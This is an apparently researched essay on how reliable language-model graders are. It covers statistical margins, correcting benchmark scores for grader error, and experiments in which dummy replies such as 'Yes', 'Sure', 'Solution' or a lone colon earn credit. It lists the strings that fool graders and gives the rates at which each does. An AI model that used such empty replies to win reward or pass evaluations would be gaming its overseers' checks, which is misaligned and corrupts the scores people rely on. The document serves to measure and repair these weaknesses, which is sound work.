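| Wrong verdicts out of 400 | Observed rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | ±4.9 points |
| 40 | 10% | ±2.9 points |
| 8 | 2% | ±1.4 points |
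| 0 | 0% | true rate could be up to 0.75% |

The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So 400 passes without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.75% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such passes, and rates above 0.1% about 3,000. Twenty passes, a common size for a quick check by hand, are compatible with a grader that fails one time in eight.

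Small differences between graders are also easy to overinterpret. If one grader accepts 8 of 400 unrelated replies and another accepts 16, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. Since both graders saw the same questions, a paired test that uses only the questions where they disagree will usually detect a real difference more reliably.

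The bound applies only to the one reply and the kind of question the tester sampled, so a bound for "Yes" does not apply to "Sure". Repeat runs add little. Submitting "Yes" five times to the same 400 questions yields 2,000 verdicts on only 400 questions, and a grader with its randomness switched off should give the same verdicts each time.

Thakur and colleagues checked their sample size by drawing five subsets of 300 questions from the 400 and recomputing Scott's pi for each. The standard deviation was about 0.013 or less for every language model. But any two such subsets share at least 200 questions, so that figure understates how much pi would change with a fresh set. By the usual formula for samples from a small pool, the true standard error is about 1.7 times as large, which is still small, so their conclusion still holds.

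### Correcting a benchmark score

Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can work backwards from the score it reports. The reported score is:

reported score = true score × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true score) × false acceptance rate

Solving for the true score gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

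true score = (reported score − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

The correction again divides by Pc. If a model's true score is 60% and the grader rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the grader reports 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 70.8%. Pc is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, so the corrected score is (0.708 − 0.30) ÷ 0.68 = 60%, which matches the true score.

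Without the correction, gaps between models shrink too. A second model with a true score of 70% would get 77.6% from the same grader, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 6.8 points. The true gap is multiplied by Pc, which is 0.68 here.

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly. People have to mark a calibration set, a sample of answers that the grader also marks, and the uncertainty in the estimated rates passes into the corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance:

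variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − S)² × A(1 − A)/m₀ + S² × B(1 − B)/m₁] ÷ Pc²

R is the reported score on n test answers, S is the corrected score, A is the false acceptance rate estimated from m₀ wrong answers, and B is the false rejection rate estimated from m₁ right answers. The published confidence interval adds small-sample adjustments. Suppose the test in the example has 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is then 60% with a margin of 7.1 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of 2.8 points, but its whole interval, from 68.0% to 73.6%, lies above the true score.

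The paper's simulations show the same thing more systematically. With a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the naive 95% interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few true scores where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The paper also recommends running a pilot with about ten answers of each kind, then giving more of the calibration labels to the kind with the greater uncertainty. In the example above, this would mean about 123 wrong answers and 77 right ones, which reduces the margin only from 7.1 points to 6.9.

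If people marked 200 answers drawn at random from the model under test and ignored the grader, the margin would be 6.8 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's. Even unlimited verdicts from the grader would reduce the corrected margin only to 5.8 points. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven graders was accurate enough to beat marking by people alone with the same number of labels, although one did on an easier benchmark. By the paper's formula, a grader with equal error rates helps only if both are below about 15%, and at that limit it helps only for a model that is right half the time.

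The correction is also unreliable when the calibration set has too few answers of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For Amazon products, the corrected figures looked reasonable. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the researchers had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

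*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a better calibration set. Its grader classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar, and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the grader's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They redrew both rates at random in each round of their error calculation, so that the final interval reflected the uncertainty from the small calibration set. This is sound practice, but the corrected figure can still depend heavily on the three dissimilar pairs that the grader labelled similar. If the grader labelled 5% of some group similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%.

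A newer method, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average verdict on all the answers and adds the average difference between human and grader verdicts on a labelled subset. A refined version gives the grader's verdicts less weight if they are of little use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches, and for yes-or-no verdicts the refined version gives more precise estimates from the same labels. But it usually needs labels for each model under test, and it also performs badly with very few labels. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels before it reports corrected results.

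### Why the error rates must not come from controls

Human labels are expensive and control answers cost almost nothing, so a tester might measure the grader's error rates on controls and put those into the correction formula. The formula seems to allow this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction stays unbiased even when the share of right answers differs between the calibration set and the test, and a tester can include controls in any proportion.

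But that result assumes that the grader treats right answers in the calibration set as it treats right answers in the test, and likewise for wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* states that the calibration examples must be representative within each class. A control answer of "Yes" doesn't represent the wrong answers that models write, nor does a verbatim copy of the reference represent the right ones.

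In the worked example, the true score is 60% and the grader reports 70.8%. The result of the "correction" depends on where the rates come from:

| Source of the error rates | False rejection | False acceptance | "Corrected" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of real answers, marked by people | 2% | 30% | 60.0% |
| Easy controls, all passed | 0% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Wrong names, some accepted | 0% | 10% | 67.6% |
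| "Yes", often accepted | 0% | 60% | 27.0% |
| "Yes", usually accepted | 0% | 75% | −16.8% |

The second row is the most dangerous because nothing looks wrong. The tester has measured the error rates and applied a published formula, but the "corrected" score is as inflated as the original. The last two rows show that unrelated controls can also make the corrected score too low, when a grader accepts them more readily than real wrong answers.

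Medical statisticians call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test that separates the gravely ill from the perfectly healthy may do much worse on the ambiguous patients in an ordinary clinic. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows the reverse case with LLM graders. It estimated error rates on a full set of comparisons and used them to correct the grader's accuracy on easier subsets. Thirty of the corrected accuracies were above 100%, 28 of them with the entire confidence interval above it.

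Even labels on real answers can mislead if the answers come from the wrong model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so a single pair of rates couldn't fit both, and the correction divides by J, which magnifies the mismatch when J is small.

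*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports the same problem between versions of coding agents, which are language models that edit software. The study covers 20 pairs of related versions, 250 programming tasks and three graders, and uses automated tests as the standard of correctness. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of that increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies sampling error in the rates. But Li also finds that graders accept more of the failed attempts as agents get more capable, even on the same tasks. This is plausible, since a better programmer presumably makes mistakes that are harder to spot. The study is observational, and software tests are an imperfect standard.

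Suppose, for example, that the new version's true score is still 60%, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 35%. The measured score is then 72.8%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 62.9%, which looks like an improvement of almost three points even though the true score has not changed. Fixed control answers would not reveal the higher false acceptance rate, because they are the same before and after the update.

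Fixed items can show whether the grader itself has changed, as Li points out. Companies update their models and engineers edit prompts and parsers, sometimes without telling the people who use the scores. If a grader rejected "Yes" 400 times out of 400 last month and 350 times out of 400 this month, the tester can tell that something in the grading system has changed without marking any new answers.

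*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses calibrated scores only if a separate check indicates that the calibration carries over to the new data. Such a check is unnecessary for control answers because they differ from real answers by design.

### Do easy controls prove anything?

It is fair to object that control answers are too easy a test. No serious benchmark depends on whether a grader can reject a reply that is only a colon, and graders now mark long arguments and computer code, so how they handle a reply like "Sure" may seem unimportant.

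Thakur and colleagues answer a similar objection to their use of trivia questions by saying that someone who can't multiply is unlikely to solve differential equations. If a grader fails on simple cases, we should doubt it on hard ones, but passing shows only that it can do the simple cases.

Failing a set of controls is stronger evidence about a grader than passing it. Suppose that a tester thinks a new grader is equally likely to be sound or faulty, that a sound grader passes the controls 95% of the time, and that a faulty one passes 60% of the time because many faults don't affect easy cases. A failure lowers the probability that the grader is sound from 50% to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most sound graders pass and many faulty ones do too.

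*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends the same asymmetry for medical graders. A grader that fails any of the first-step tests should not be used, and one that passes them all must still face a second set, which includes cases with known errors of varying severity. As an example of the asymmetry, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a study of 102 items in which the graders passed every check based on cloned answers but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness.

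Passing a control test should count for little, and a paper that reports only perfect results on controls has not validated its grader. I would still run the controls, because they take very little effort and catching a failure can save weeks of work on meaningless scores.

The weak spot in the multiplication analogy is its assumption that the controls are an easier version of the real task. This seems right for verbatim references and obviously wrong names. If a grader rejects 4% of exact copies of the reference, it will probably reject at least 4% of correct answers that are worded differently, so the control result is a rough minimum for the real error rate.

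Thakur and colleagues suspect that a grader can compare a wrong name with the reference quite well and still get confused about what it should be marking when the reply is unrelated, such as a bare "Yes". If so, rejecting "Yes" is a separate skill, and a grader could fail at it while marking ordinary answers acceptably. That failure may hardly affect the scores on a benchmark where every model writes a proper answer, but it matters much more if a model can get credit for an empty phrase.

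## Experiments with fixed correct and wrong answers

The idea that "Yes" can mislead an otherwise decent grader comes from an experiment by Thakur and colleagues. They gave graders only control answers, and some graders failed even though most of these answers were far easier to mark than anything a real model writes.

### Four dummy models on 400 trivia questions

Thakur and colleagues drew 400 questions at random from TriviaQA, a collection of 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They used the same questions for nine real models and for four dummies that each give the same kind of reply every time. A grader that marks all four dummies returns 1,600 verdicts.

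The full study uses eleven language models as graders: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, seven versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and JudgeLM 7B. (B stands for billion parameters.) The chart for the dummy test in the November 2024 version of the paper includes all of them except the two Llama-3.1 models.

Each dummy's benchmark score, like a real model's, is the share of its answers that the grader accepts. The researchers estimate that the dummy test took 15 hours on a graphics processor and no human labour, compared with 26 hours of human labour for the other reported experiments.

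| Dummy's reply | Score from a perfect grader | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer, word for word | 100% | Many graders sometimes rejected it |
| "Yes" | 0% | Misled several graders, above all Llama-2 70B |
| "Sure" | 0% | Same as for "Yes" |
| The question, repeated | 0% | Graders handled it well |

The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a bar chart without printed values, so we can tell which replies caused trouble but not how often.

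The echo result is the most surprising, because a grader that relied on shared vocabulary should reject "Yes" and accept the repeated question. These graders did roughly the opposite, so simple word matching can't explain their mistakes.

Thakur and colleagues assume that "Yes" and "Sure" are always wrong, but they don't mention removing yes/no questions. The omission probably makes little difference, because trivia questions usually ask for a name, a place or a date.

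They single out Llama-2 70B because it marked many dummy answers wrongly despite fairly high agreement with humans on real answers. Its Scott's pi was 0.69, the sixth highest of the eleven graders, and its percent agreement was about 90%. A user could not tell from those two figures that the grader might give credit for a dummy answer such as "Sure".

Llama-2 70B overrated all nine real models by between 5 and 18 points, which fits its leniency value of 0.99. But general leniency can't fully explain why it accepted dummy answers, because Mistral 7B overrated the same models by almost the same amounts and the researchers don't single it out for that problem.

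The two graders also differed in how well they ranked the models. Mistral 7B had a slightly lower pi than Llama-2 70B (0.66) but ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Llama-2 70B's average correlation was 0.84, the second lowest of the eleven. This may be related to its results on the dummy answers, since a grader whose verdict sometimes doesn't depend on the answer should have trouble telling models apart. However, the evidence comes from only one grader, and the correlations come from repeated samples of six models each.

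### Why a grader might reject an exact copy

Language models can reject an answer that matches a reference word for word, which is odd because exact string matching never does. The order of the references may be one reason, since graders tend to favour answers that match a reference near the top of the list.

Thakur and colleagues tested whether the order of the reference answers changes a grader's verdict. They kept the prompt, question and candidate answer the same, shuffled the references into three different orders, and measured the share of questions on which the grader gave the same verdict all three times. They plotted the results for five graders but didn't print the values. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B were more consistent than the two smaller Llama-2 models.

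In the Aberdeen example, the references differ only in an article, a capital letter and the leftover "(disambiguation)", so their order cannot affect whether an answer is right. When the verdict changes with the order, the grader must be wrong for at least one order.

A grader that mainly reads the top of the list could therefore reject an exact copy of a reference near the bottom. The paper doesn't say which reference the dummy copied, so it is unclear whether this happened in the dummy test. If the dummy always copied the first one, the order of the references is unlikely to have caused the rejections.

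The paper also suggests that small graders sometimes miss information in the prompt and rely instead on what they learned in training. Such a grader would reject an answer copied word for word from the reference list whenever it conflicted with that training, regardless of its position in the list. Swapping the reference for a different answer would test this explanation directly.

The shuffling test has no condition in which the order stays the same, so some of the changed verdicts could be ordinary variation between runs. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a grader that always printed "correct" would get a perfect score. Llama-2 70B's consistent verdicts are therefore no evidence that it reads the whole list.

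### Which real wrong answers got through

None of the four dummies gives a wrong answer that addresses the question, such as the name of another tennis player. For errors of that sort, the best evidence in the paper comes from real answers. Thakur and colleagues coded 900 outputs from the base version of Llama-2 7B by hand, according to the type of error. They then calculated how many errors of each type two of the best graders had rejected:

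| Type of error | Share of wrong answers, as printed | Rejected by GPT-4 Turbo | Rejected by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few entities | 2.47% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Too many entities | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | 1.23% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both graders caught nearly all the wrong names and missed most of the vague answers. This supports the guess that graders are good at comparing a rival answer with the reference. If the wrong controls had all been wrong names, both graders would have scored very well.

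However, the shares add up to 130.6%, and answers with more than one error can't explain the excess. If 86.9% of the wrong answers name a wrong entity and 37.3% are under-specified, at least 24.2% must have both faults. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 1.7% of the answers that name a wrong entity, so it must have rejected nearly all the answers with both faults. It would then have caught more than 60% of the under-specified answers, but the table gives 33.9%.

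The 37.3% share of under-specified answers most likely contains a stray digit. If the share is 7.3%, the column adds up to 100.6%. GPT-4 Turbo would then have accepted about 8% of all the wrong answers and Llama-3 70B about 10.5%, close to the 9.0% and 11.7% implied by the main experiment. With 37.3%, GPT-4 Turbo would have accepted at least a quarter of this model's wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with its overall record.

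If that is right, there were only about 30 under-specified answers, and the 33.9% has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap between under-specified answers and wrong names is still much too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the graders were at fault, because the main grading prompt left out the human markers' rule against under-specified answers. When Thakur and colleagues tried longer prompts with guidelines, the three best graders agreed with humans only slightly more often. The rule could still have solved the problem completely. If the 7.3% is right, under-specified answers were so rare that catching every one would have raised agreement by less than two percentage points.

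Chae and colleagues report the reverse on the fire-safety benchmark, where their grader could reject a vague answer that a human marker would accept. Whether a vague answer counts as a false acceptance or a false rejection therefore depends heavily on what the human markers were told.

The "other" row is probably based on only five answers. Catch rates of 20% and 40% fit one and two answers out of five, and five answers would be 1.23% of 405 wrong ones, a plausible number among 900 outputs. The paper's example for this row is a polite admission that the model doesn't know the answer. If the other four were similar, GPT-4 Turbo accepted four out of five replies that made no claim. But the category covers anything that fits nowhere else, and five answers are too few to support a conclusion.

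The mix of errors also depends on the model being graded. In a separate comparison of two versions of Llama-2 70B on the 400 questions, the chat version named a plausible but wrong entity substantially more often than the base version, while most other types of error were about equally common. Good graders catch wrong entities best. A grader could therefore have a lower false acceptance rate on the chat model's answers than on the base model's, even if it handled each type of error the same way for both.

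### How far the trivia results reach

Thakur and colleagues say more studies are needed on how results for short factual answers carry over to other tasks. Graders more often compare two long answers or mark complex ones, and how a grader marks the reply "Yes" to a trivia question doesn't show how it would treat an empty paragraph in an essay.

Another limit is the main grading prompt, which has only 58 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested three other prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens, but report only how these affected agreement with humans. The weaker graders agreed less with humans when the instructions got longer, so it is hard to predict whether a longer prompt would have reduced or increased their errors on the dummy answers.

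All the graders date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers last used GPT-4 Turbo in September 2024, so their results are not evidence that current models accept "Sure". Thakur and colleagues point out that adding a grader to their set-up requires only computing power, and they hope others will do so. Someone may have rerun the dummy test on models from 2025 or 2026, but none of the works discussed here includes such a rerun.

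Graders can still be lenient. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies graders that are built on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models and used to train other models. These graders estimate the probability that an answer is correct and accept it if the estimate is above a threshold. At the default threshold, they accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers.

To bring the share of all answers accepted down to 35%, the threshold had to be raised to between 0.97 and 0.998. The drawback is that most of the answers rejected at that level were ones the grader had rated as probably correct. The wrong answers in this study came from a model and were not planted, so the rates don't directly measure how often a grader accepts planted replies such as "Yes" or "Sure".

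### Planted answers written by language models

Fixed replies are easy to produce but unrealistic, and writing a plausible wrong answer for every item by hand is slow. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software, developed at the RAND Corporation, that uses language models to write these answers. In what the paper calls a label flip, one model rewrites a real response so that the right verdict is reversed while the topic and structure stay the same. A second model checks the rewrite, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it.

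Damaging real answers is a slightly older idea. Dev and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and others, who added errors of fact, reasoning, coherence or instruction-following to answers and found that graders often missed them.

The software also produces versions that should not change the verdict, including paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, copies with different spacing, and exact repeats. In every test, the grader's score is the share of items on which its verdict matches the expected one.

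Dev and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as graders. These models are newer than the trivia graders, but their makers have since released stronger ones. The graders marked material from four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether models give harmful answers, AgentHarm does the same for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and PERSUADE contains school pupils' essays scored from 1 to 6.

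The table shows how often each grader gave the expected verdict on planted material. The FORTRESS counts follow from the paper's summary tables.

| Planted material | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, label flips | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| AgentHarm, violation added | 11 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| AgentHarm, edited to satisfy the rubric | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
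| PERSUADE, essays written to a set score | 58% | 77% | 66% | 71% |

For AgentHarm, "Claude" means Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5 because its written reasoning often did not match the score it gave. They would not have seen this mismatch if the grader had given only a one-word verdict.

On HarmBench, the graders averaged 63% on label flips, ranging from 53% to 80%. These percentages are consistent with 15 items, although the paper reports ten. On FORTRESS, the average was exactly 50%, which is chance level.

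These results look alarming, but the samples are tiny. A grader that gets 5 out of 10 could have a true rate from about 19% to 81%, so the FORTRESS row is not enough to rank the four graders. Dev and colleagues kept the samples small because of the cost of altering and reviewing every item, and they call the findings preliminary. They observed that Llama 4 Maverick tends to be the most reliable grader, at a fraction of the price of the others, but this needs a larger test before anyone chooses a grader on that basis.

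A more serious problem is that some flipped answers may have been mislabeled. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini's safety rules prevented this, GPT-4o mini did the checking instead, so it sometimes checked its own rewrites. If a model declines to write something harmful, the "harmful" version may still be harmless, in which case a grader that leaves its verdict unchanged is right.

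The human review gives some reason to doubt the labels for FORTRESS and HarmBench. The reviewers edited none of the altered answers for these two benchmarks. For AgentHarm they edited 14 of the 16 transcripts with an added violation, mainly because safety restrictions had limited what the rewriting model would produce. The same restrictions probably caused some trouble on FORTRESS and HarmBench, which also deal with harmful content. The graders also did much better on the heavily edited transcripts than on the unedited label flips. Better labels may be part of the reason, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

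AgentHarm has separate tests for transcripts that break the rubric and transcripts that satisfy it, so its results distinguish missed violations from false flags. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right on 26 of 32 transcripts. Claude missed five violations and wrongly flagged one acceptable transcript, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four acceptable transcripts. But with only 16 transcripts of each type, a difference of three could easily be chance.

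The exact repeats also provide a baseline for the other results. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout, such as extra blank lines, generally do more harm than changes in wording. But on the essays, the graders averaged 42.5% over the three layout tests and only 37.5% on exact repeats, so layout cannot explain their low scores. On FORTRESS, they averaged 78% with a changed layout and 83% on exact repeats. Only HarmBench shows a sizeable drop, from 68% on exact repeats to 56% with a changed layout, and that is based on about 15 items.

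The essays also show how planted material can make a grader look more accurate than it is. To produce them, the software asks a model for an essay that deserves a particular score, has another model score it, and tries again if the score doesn't match. On average, the four graders gave these essays the expected score 68% of the time, against 37.5% for the repeated student essays. GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.23 points on the planted essays and 0.93 points on the students' essays. The checking step probably explains much of this gap, because it favours essays that at least one language model already scores as intended, and many student essays would not pass that check.

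## Experiments with replies that contain no answer

The trivia experiment showed that some graders accept "Yes" and "Sure", but Thakur and colleagues didn't report how often. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* gives exact acceptance rates for ten other replies, using 18,252 questions instead of 400. The researchers, from Tencent AI Lab and two American universities, began measuring these rates after a grader rewarded empty phrases in one of their training runs.

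### Ten replies and five question sets

The ten replies are a single space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and one word each in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The paper treats the last three as translations of "Solution", although the Spanish word, "Respuesta", means "answer". None of these replies answers any question, so all ten are unrelated controls.

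The graders saw the question, the reply and the reference answer. In the paper's example of a false acceptance, Ali has $21, Leila gives him half of her $100, and the question is how much he has now. The reference answer is 71, but the grader accepts the reply "Solution".

The researchers instructed the general-purpose graders to reply with only YES or NO, and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A missing rule therefore can't explain why these graders accepted replies that contained no answer, though it might explain why other graders accepted vague trivia answers. The researchers also tested graders that other teams had trained for marking, each with its own usual prompt.

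| Grader | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Same verdict as GPT-4o on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | – |
| Omni-Judge (trained for marking) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
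| General-Verifier (trained for marking) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 86% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

The average weights each reply and each question set equally. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set. Sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points for a single rate on the smallest set and 1.4 points on a set of 5,000.

These rates matter even on benchmarks where every model tries to answer. Suppose a model hits its length limit on 5% of the questions and leaves only "Let's solve this problem step by step." On school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted that reply 53.6% of the time, so the model would gain about 2.7 points for questions it didn't answer. With Llama-3 70B as the grader, the model would gain 4.3 points.

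The newest grader in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and later models may have quite different rates. Anyone who uses a later model as a grader can measure its rates by having it grade the same ten strings.

### What agreement failed to show

The last column of the table comes from a separate test with 2,500 ordinary answers, 500 for each question set, all written by Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 95% of them, which makes it an excellent grader by the usual standard, but it accepts two-thirds of replies that contain no answer. General-Verifier has the lowest agreement with GPT-4o in the table and one of the lowest average rates of false acceptance.

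GPT-4o is a questionable standard, since it accepts some empty replies itself. Five of the researchers later marked 500 of the answers by hand, and Qwen2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.88 with their majority verdict, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. So human marks would not have exposed the fault either. Even if one in a hundred ordinary answers had been an empty phrase, agreement could have fallen by at most about one percentage point.

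The same figures show that Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty replies much more often than ordinary wrong answers. On the ordinary answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o rejected at least 25% of the answers. Even if the 5% on which the graders disagreed were all wrong answers that Qwen accepted, Qwen accepted at most about 20% of the wrong answers (5 ÷ 25), with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. It accepted the ten empty replies at a rate of 66.8%. The two-parameter model assumes that a grader accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often, so it cannot account for both rates.

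### Why one control string is not enough

General-Verifier's average of 9.7% conceals an extreme spread. The next table averages each reply over the five question sets, using the rates printed in the paper:

| Reply | General-Verifier | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 45.2% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Full stop | 0.5% | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Comma | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Colon | 3.8% | 10.4% | 24.6% |
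| "Thought process:" | 44.8% | 19.0% | 12.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 1.9% | 34.8% | 22.8% |
| "Solution" | 0.3% | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| Chinese word | 0.0% | 19.7% | 3.8% |
| Japanese word | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| "Respuesta" | 0.2% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

Two of the ten replies account for more than 90% of General-Verifier's false acceptances, and it accepts the other eight less than 1% of the time on average. A test that used only "Solution" as a control would make General-Verifier look almost perfect and GPT-4o look poor, while a test that used only "Thought process:" would rank GPT-4o higher. On 933 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" about 812 times and "Solution" about once.

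Tiny changes to the wording also affect how often a grader accepts a reply. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 29.8% of the time but "The solution" only 7.0%. It is hard to see why a grader that compares the reply with the reference would treat them differently.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of reply. These are the averages over all ten replies:

| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
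|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (facts and common sense) | 6,000 | 10.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 5,000 | 20.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 21.5% | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 5,000 | 17.5% | 6.3% | 25.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 933 | 3.6% | 0.4% | 28.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the most reliable of the three models on the first three sets and the least reliable on the last two. A tester who checked it only on general questions would have missed its 57.7% rate for a blank space on MATH, shown in the first table.

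*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* warns that pooling blank replies with ordinary text can make an edge-case failure look like a general one, because a blank can test the software instead of the grader. The concern is reasonable here, since the blank has the highest failure rate of any reply for Claude Sonnet 4 and, on average, for General-Verifier. But the failures are not confined to blanks. Without them, Claude's average failure rate falls only from 12.4% to 10.8%, and its highest rate is still 53.6%, for a reply of just a colon on MATH. General-Verifier's average falls from 9.7% to 5.8%.

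A reasonable minimum is to run several strings of different kinds on every question set the grader will mark, and to publish the worst rate beside the average. The ten replies leave out "Yes" and the echo control.

### Reasoning first and taking a vote

Two common ways to get better verdicts from a language model are to have it reason step by step before it decides, and to take the majority of several verdicts. The researchers tried both at once on four graders, with five verdicts for each reply. They compared these results with a single direct verdict, averaged over the ten replies and five question sets:

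| Grader | One direct verdict | Reasoning and a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |

Three of the four improved, though none to an acceptable level, and the fourth, which had been the best, became three times worse. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B worsened from 12.8% to 87.6%. The effect also varied with the subject. Qwen2.5 72B improved from 51.4% to 5.3% on facts and common sense but got worse on both GSM8K and MATH.

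The researchers changed two things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Voting, at least, is not a dependable remedy, because it makes an error rarer only if the grader makes it less than half the time. If a grader accepts a reply with no answer 30% of the time at random, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 16% of the time. If the grader accepts it 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

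### Training a grader to reject empty openings

The researchers also tried to fix the fault by training. They started with 160,000 examples that another team had released, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. They then added 20,000 new examples. To make these, they had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to questions from the same data, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it NO. One of these sentences is just a statement that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations.

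They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on all 180,000 examples. The other team had already trained the same model on the original 160,000, which makes a useful comparison:

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B as a grader | Average false acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The repair clearly worked on these ten replies, but most of the improvement came with the ordinary training examples, before any empty openings were added. Part of that early improvement may come from the prompt, since the untrained model used a different one. The added examples made a visible difference mainly on the open questions of NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

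Qwen2.5 72B supplied the verdicts in the original 160,000 examples. Oddly, the smaller model trained on those verdicts accepts hardly any empty replies, although Qwen2.5 72B itself accepts two-thirds of them. This is presumably because the original examples are ordinary answers, which Qwen2.5 72B grades well.

None of the ten replies used to test the repaired grader was in its training data, but some are very similar to it. "Let's solve this problem step by step." is the sort of sentence GPT-4o mini uses to begin a solution. The punctuation marks are less similar, yet the rate for a colon on NaturalReasoning also fell, from 11.0% to 2.9%, so the training had some effect beyond openings. The test doesn't include empty phrases from the middle or end of a solution, which the researchers name as future work. It also doesn't show how the grader would treat a repeated question, or anything else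 a model might produce during long training against this grader.

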